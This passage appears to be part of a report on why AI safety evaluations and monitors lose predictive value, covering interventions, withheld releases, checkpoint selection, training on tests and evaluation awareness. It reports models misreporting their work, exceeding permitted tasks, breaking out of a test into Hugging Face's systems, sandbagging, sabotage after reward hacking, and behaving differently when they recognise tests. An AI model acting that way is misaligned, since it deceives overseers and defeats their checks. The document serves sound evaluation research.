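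A gate can block an update only while the old version remains available. If the provider has already replaced the model under the same name, the company learns of the problem after its users have started using the new version. The company then has to switch to another model, restrict what the system can do, or turn it off until the tests are complete.

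## When testing or intervention changes the outcome

Acting on a correct forecast can make it look wrong. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of a company's 1,000 AI agents, and 60 of those 100 would have caused harm. The company patches all 100, which prevents harm in 50 of the 60 cases. Its records then show harm from only 10 flagged agents, so 10 per cent of the flags appear correct instead of 60 per cent. If 27 of the 900 unflagged agents also cause harm, the share of harmful agents that the monitor appears to have flagged falls too, from 60 of 87 to 10 of 37.

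| | If nobody had acted | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged agents that cause harm | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other agents that cause harm | 27 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
| Detection rate | 69% | 27% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 9% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.59 |

The company's records contain only the right-hand column. Anyone who judged the monitor by those figures might switch it off, and the 50 cases would come back. Refitting the forecast to these records could have the same effect, because the forecast for a flagged agent would fall to 10 per cent and a company with an alarm threshold of 20 per cent would stop patching.

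If p is the risk without a patch and e is the share of harm that the patch prevents, then

observed rate = p × (1 − e)

In the example, this is 0.60 × (1 − 0.83) = 0.10. An evaluator who knows e can calculate p, but a small error in e changes p a lot. Assuming that the patch prevents 80 per cent of the harm gives a p of 50 per cent, while assuming 90 per cent gives 100 per cent.

### When good accuracy hides harm

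*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a medical prediction model can harm patients and still look accurate. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped.

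In a hypothetical example with 100 patients for each kind of tumour, 70 slow-tumour patients and 40 fast-tumour patients survive for six months when the hospital treats everyone. Under the new policy, 70 slow-tumour patients still survive and only 20 fast-tumour patients do. Twenty more people die, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

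Whether a change in AUROC is good or bad depends on what the model's users did before. The proof assumes a two-valued predictor, an old policy that treated everybody alike, a new policy that does not, and an unchanged mix of cases. Under those conditions, only one group's treatment changes, so the change in AUROC shows whether that group's outcomes moved towards or away from the other group's. Two of the cases that van Amsterdam and colleagues list correspond to common decisions about AI systems.

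| Old policy | New policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system has the extra safeguard | Only flagged systems have it | The safeguard made harm more common | The safeguard prevented harm |
| Every system has the safeguard | Only flagged systems have it | Removing it from the others prevented harm | Removing it from the others caused harm |

The patched agents are an example of the first row. An example of the second is a company that had human reviewers watching every agent and then, to save money, kept them only for flagged agents. AUROC would probably fall in both cases, because safeguards usually help, but the fall would be a success for the first company and a failure for the second.

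Calibration does not solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated under the new policy only where the treatment has not changed or has no effect. In the agent example, a forecast of 60 per cent was right for flagged agents when nobody acted. It would remain right after the patch only if 60 per cent of them still caused harm, which would mean the patch had achieved nothing. The theorem applies to a forecast of what happens under the old policy. An evaluator could instead forecast the risk after a patch, 10 per cent here, and that forecast could be both calibrated and useful.

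This argument also applies outside medicine, wherever an alarm triggers an action that changes the outcome. Its assumptions are harder to meet with AI systems, because engineers are usually already fixing some systems and not others before a company has a monitor, and because updates and new users change the mix of cases. A fall in AUROC could therefore mean either that the patches worked or that an update broke the predictor. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention that poor generalization could also explain such a fall in medicine, and they offer their list of cases for judging past deployments that nobody evaluated properly, not for evaluating new ones.

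For new models, they recommend giving some caregivers access to the predictions at random and comparing the outcomes of all their patients. A developer could likewise give randomly chosen operations teams access to the monitor. The comparison would show whether using the monitor reduces total harm, counting any harm from false alarms, even if nobody could say which individual alarms were correct. Comparing harm before and after the monitor's introduction gives weaker evidence because other policies may have changed at the same time.

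### A model that was never released

The most drastic response to a bad test result is to cancel the release, which removes the outcome the test was meant to predict. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

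Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra may well have been the right decision, but nobody can find out how the model would have behaved with the public. The case therefore cannot count as either a correct alarm or a false one. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the regression and continue refining the underlying model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but that is a different model, so its behaviour cannot show how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved.

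If developers release only the models that pass a test, the resulting record cannot validate the test. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, releases the 80 that pass and withholds the 20 that fail, and 4 of the released models cause serious harm. This record is equally consistent with a worthless test and a very good one. If none of the 20 withheld models would have caused serious harm, the test's detection rate was 0 out of 4 and its false-alarm rate was 20 out of 96, or 21 per cent. If all 20 would have, its detection rate was 20 out of 24, or 83 per cent, and there were no false alarms.

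The methods for censoring do not help when systems drop out because of their scores, as the shelved models did. Behaviour during internal use can provide some evidence, but tests increasingly determine whether a model is used internally at all. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it. This should prevent some of the internal incidents that would have shown whether the test was right.

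### Recovering the missing outcomes

Evaluators can recover some of this information in four ways, each of which depends on its own assumptions.

| Remedy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Recording every action taken | Staff log informal fixes as well as official ones |
| Continuing flagged copies in isolation | The copies behave as they would in real use, and cannot get out |
| Randomising the response | The harm is negligible, staff keep to the assignment, and systems do not affect one another |
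| Weighting by the probability of intervention | The log contains everything that influenced both the decision and the harm, and some systems of every kind were left alone |

The log should include the forecast, the time of the alarm, and what action was taken, when and why. If an engineer rewrites the system prompt after seeing a worrying score and nobody records this intervention, the evaluator will treat the system as untouched. Even with a complete log, the evaluator can't see what would have happened without the action, but needs the log to use the other methods.

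The developer can replace or restrict the real system and keep running a flagged copy in isolation, using recorded conversations and simulated tools. Of the four methods, this comes closest to showing what the system would have done without intervention. It is also the only one that could provide evidence about a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, because the developer still has the weights. Its accuracy depends on the simulation, and OpenAI's simulated releases underestimated one behaviour 21-fold. Harm that develops through the reactions of real people may not appear. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems from an internal test.

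For a minor fault, such as asking users for needless confirmation, the company could patch a random half of the flagged agents immediately and the rest a week later. The agents that wait show whether the forecasts were right, and the difference between the halves shows how well the patch works. If 12 of 20 waiting agents develop the fault, the estimated risk is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 36 to 81 per cent. Nobody could justify such a delay for serious harm, and a forecast that works for minor faults may not work for serious ones.

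Weighting is meant to give the same answer when the decisions were not random. In the example of the 100 flagged agents, the company might have patched 80 per cent of the 50 with the highest scores and 20 per cent of the other 50. Without a patch, 80 per cent of the high scorers and 40 per cent of the others would cause harm.

| Flagged agents | Left alone | Of these, harmful | Weight of each | Weighted total | Weighted harmful |
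|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with the highest scores | 10 | 8 | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| 50 others | 40 | 16 | 1.25 | 50 | 20 |
| All | 50 | 24 | | 100 | 60 |

Of the 50 agents left alone, 24 caused harm. That rate of 48 per cent is too low because the company had patched most of the dangerous ones. Weighting corrects it by making each untouched agent stand for the similar agents that received a patch. If qᵢ is the probability that the company patched agent i, and yᵢ is 1 if the agent caused harm and 0 if it did not, then

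estimated risk = Σ [ yᵢ / (1 − qᵢ) ] / Σ [ 1 / (1 − qᵢ) ], summed over the agents left alone

which gives the correct 60 per cent. The estimate would be wrong if engineers had also acted on something that the log leaves out, such as a customer's complaint. It also becomes unstable when the company leaves very few agents alone. If it patches 98 per cent of the most dangerous kind, each of the remaining ones counts 50 times, so a single unusual agent can change the result.

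When the company always intervenes, q is 1 and the formula divides by zero. If OpenAI would never release a model with GPT-6.1 Astra's results, no weighting can estimate what the model would have done after release. A responsible developer is more likely to always intervene when the forecast harm is serious, so weighting works better for less serious harms.

### Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint

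A test can also lose its predictive value because developers use it to choose between models. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true harmful-answer rate of 5 per cent, and a developer tests each with 500 independent answers. The standard error is about 1 percentage point, and the lowest of the ten scores will average about 3.5 per cent. A developer who picks that checkpoint will seem to have reduced harm by nearly a third, but the improvement will disappear in use.

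If the checkpoints really do differ, choosing the best score is still sensible, but part of its lead will be luck. When the true values and the noise both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of a checkpoint's true rate is

average rate + r × (its measured rate − average rate)

where r is the test's reliability, the share of variation in scores that is real. With an average of 5 per cent, a reliability of 0.5 and a best measured rate of 2 per cent, the expected true rate is 3.5 per cent.

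The developer can remove most of this bias by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions and reporting only the second result.

### Training on the signal

Training can create differences between models that choosing between existing checkpoints cannot. If a developer trains a model on the test, or on very similar material, the model can learn to do well on those questions without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The old relation between score and outcome then no longer holds. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, treats contamination or "Goodharting" as a separate risk in its assessment of the training process.

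Safety training can improve a model's test results without fixing its behaviour elsewhere, even when the training does not use the test questions. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model became misaligned after learning to cheat on programming exercises taken from Anthropic's real training, and it attempted sabotage when working as a programming agent. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts was then enough to make the model look aligned in chat tests, but it continued to misbehave in agent tasks.

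Anyone following only the chat scores would have seen the model become misaligned and then recover. The researchers had deliberately taught the model about ways to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. More varied safety training reduced the problem, which is consistent with the idea that the original training was too similar to the chat tests and too different from the agents' work.

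After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. A fall that large is very unlikely to be noise. It could mean that GPT-6 Astra respects limits in general, that its training covered situations much like the test, or that it recognised the test.

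Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated its alignment evidence to clarify which tests it had built after training and how this test related to the training and to the incident. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. If a test was built after training, direct training on it cannot explain a good result. But a developer that has just had a serious incident will probably train against that kind of behaviour, so the new test may still resemble the training.

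To keep a signal useful for prediction, a developer needs at least one test that isn't used in training or in choosing checkpoints. This protection weakens if the developer sees a bad result, changes the training and tests again, because the result has then influenced the model. After enough rounds, the developer is in effect optimizing for the reserved test too. The log of interventions should therefore include each time someone changed a model because of a test result.

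### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can change the outcome of a test without any such training. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This matters for a series of measurements because awareness can rise from one release to the next. If a is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, then

measured rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

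Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs when it is unaware of the test and in 1 per cent when it is aware. If awareness rises from 20 to 80 per cent between two releases, the measured rate falls from 4.2 to 1.8 per cent, even though behaviour in real use may not have changed. An evaluator who knew only that the second release had 80 per cent awareness and 1.8 per cent misbehaviour could conclude that the unaware rate was at most 1.8 / 0.2, or 9 per cent. As awareness approaches 100 per cent, this limit rises until it no longer rules out any rate.

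Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested. A year later, according to Transformer, Apollo found higher rates of awareness in GPT-6 Astra and said that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, while the two did about equally well on most alignment tests.

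These measurements are uncertain. Evaluators usually search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which misses any recognition that the model does not write down. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts without such remarks, but acknowledges that this is far from enough to establish whether the model recognized the tests. Transformer points out that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The number of remarks could therefore fall while awareness rises.

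The number can also rise for other reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that such remarks increased by about 30 per cent between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them, with no large change in how it reasoned about tests. The clear cases came mostly from the most extreme scenarios, which can themselves change how a model behaves. This makes it hard to measure the effect of awareness by comparing runs with and without these remarks.

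Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. Business Standard reports that Anthropic found scenarios in which its models recognised an evaluation and behaved differently. Apollo provides weaker evidence, since it concluded only that awareness could explain the results. The Hugging Face incident is also inconclusive. OpenAI described models that had become intent on solving an evaluation but, as Business Standard notes, did not explicitly conclude that they knew they were being tested.

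Believing that nothing is at stake can also lead a model to do something harmful that it might otherwise have avoided. In a letter from the US Congress to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office quotes the company's account of an incident involving its Mythos 5 model. The model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but it concluded that it was still in a simulation, when the systems were in fact real. Some tests may therefore overstate how often a model would misbehave when it knows that the consequences are real, and some deployments may be more dangerous than expected because the model mistakes them for tests.

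A better experiment would give a model two versions of the same task that differ only in their clues that it is a test, and repeat this with many tasks. If misbehaviour changes consistently with the clues, awareness probably affects it. It is hard to change the clues without changing the task, since a more realistic file system or a longer conversation may also give the model more opportunities to misbehave. Lower awareness also doesn't guarantee an accurate test. GPT-5.2 rarely suspected that OpenAI's simulated conversations were tests, but some forecasts based on such conversations were still far off.

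In the meantime, developers have to decide how much to rely on such tests. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used pre-deployment alignment tests as part of its case about sabotage by Anthropic's own models. It argued that the models had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and only limited, context-dependent misalignment, and that there was little significant contamination. Anthropic published another edition on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this edition gave a less favourable verdict than the February one.

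According to Business Standard, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 reporting that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that this weakens behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. It also considers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test, for example to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on transcripts of real internal work, but it also plans to keep evidence that does not depend on a convincing test, such as monitoring during deployment. It acknowledges that models may also understand how this monitoring works better than researchers think, and could then exploit its gaps.
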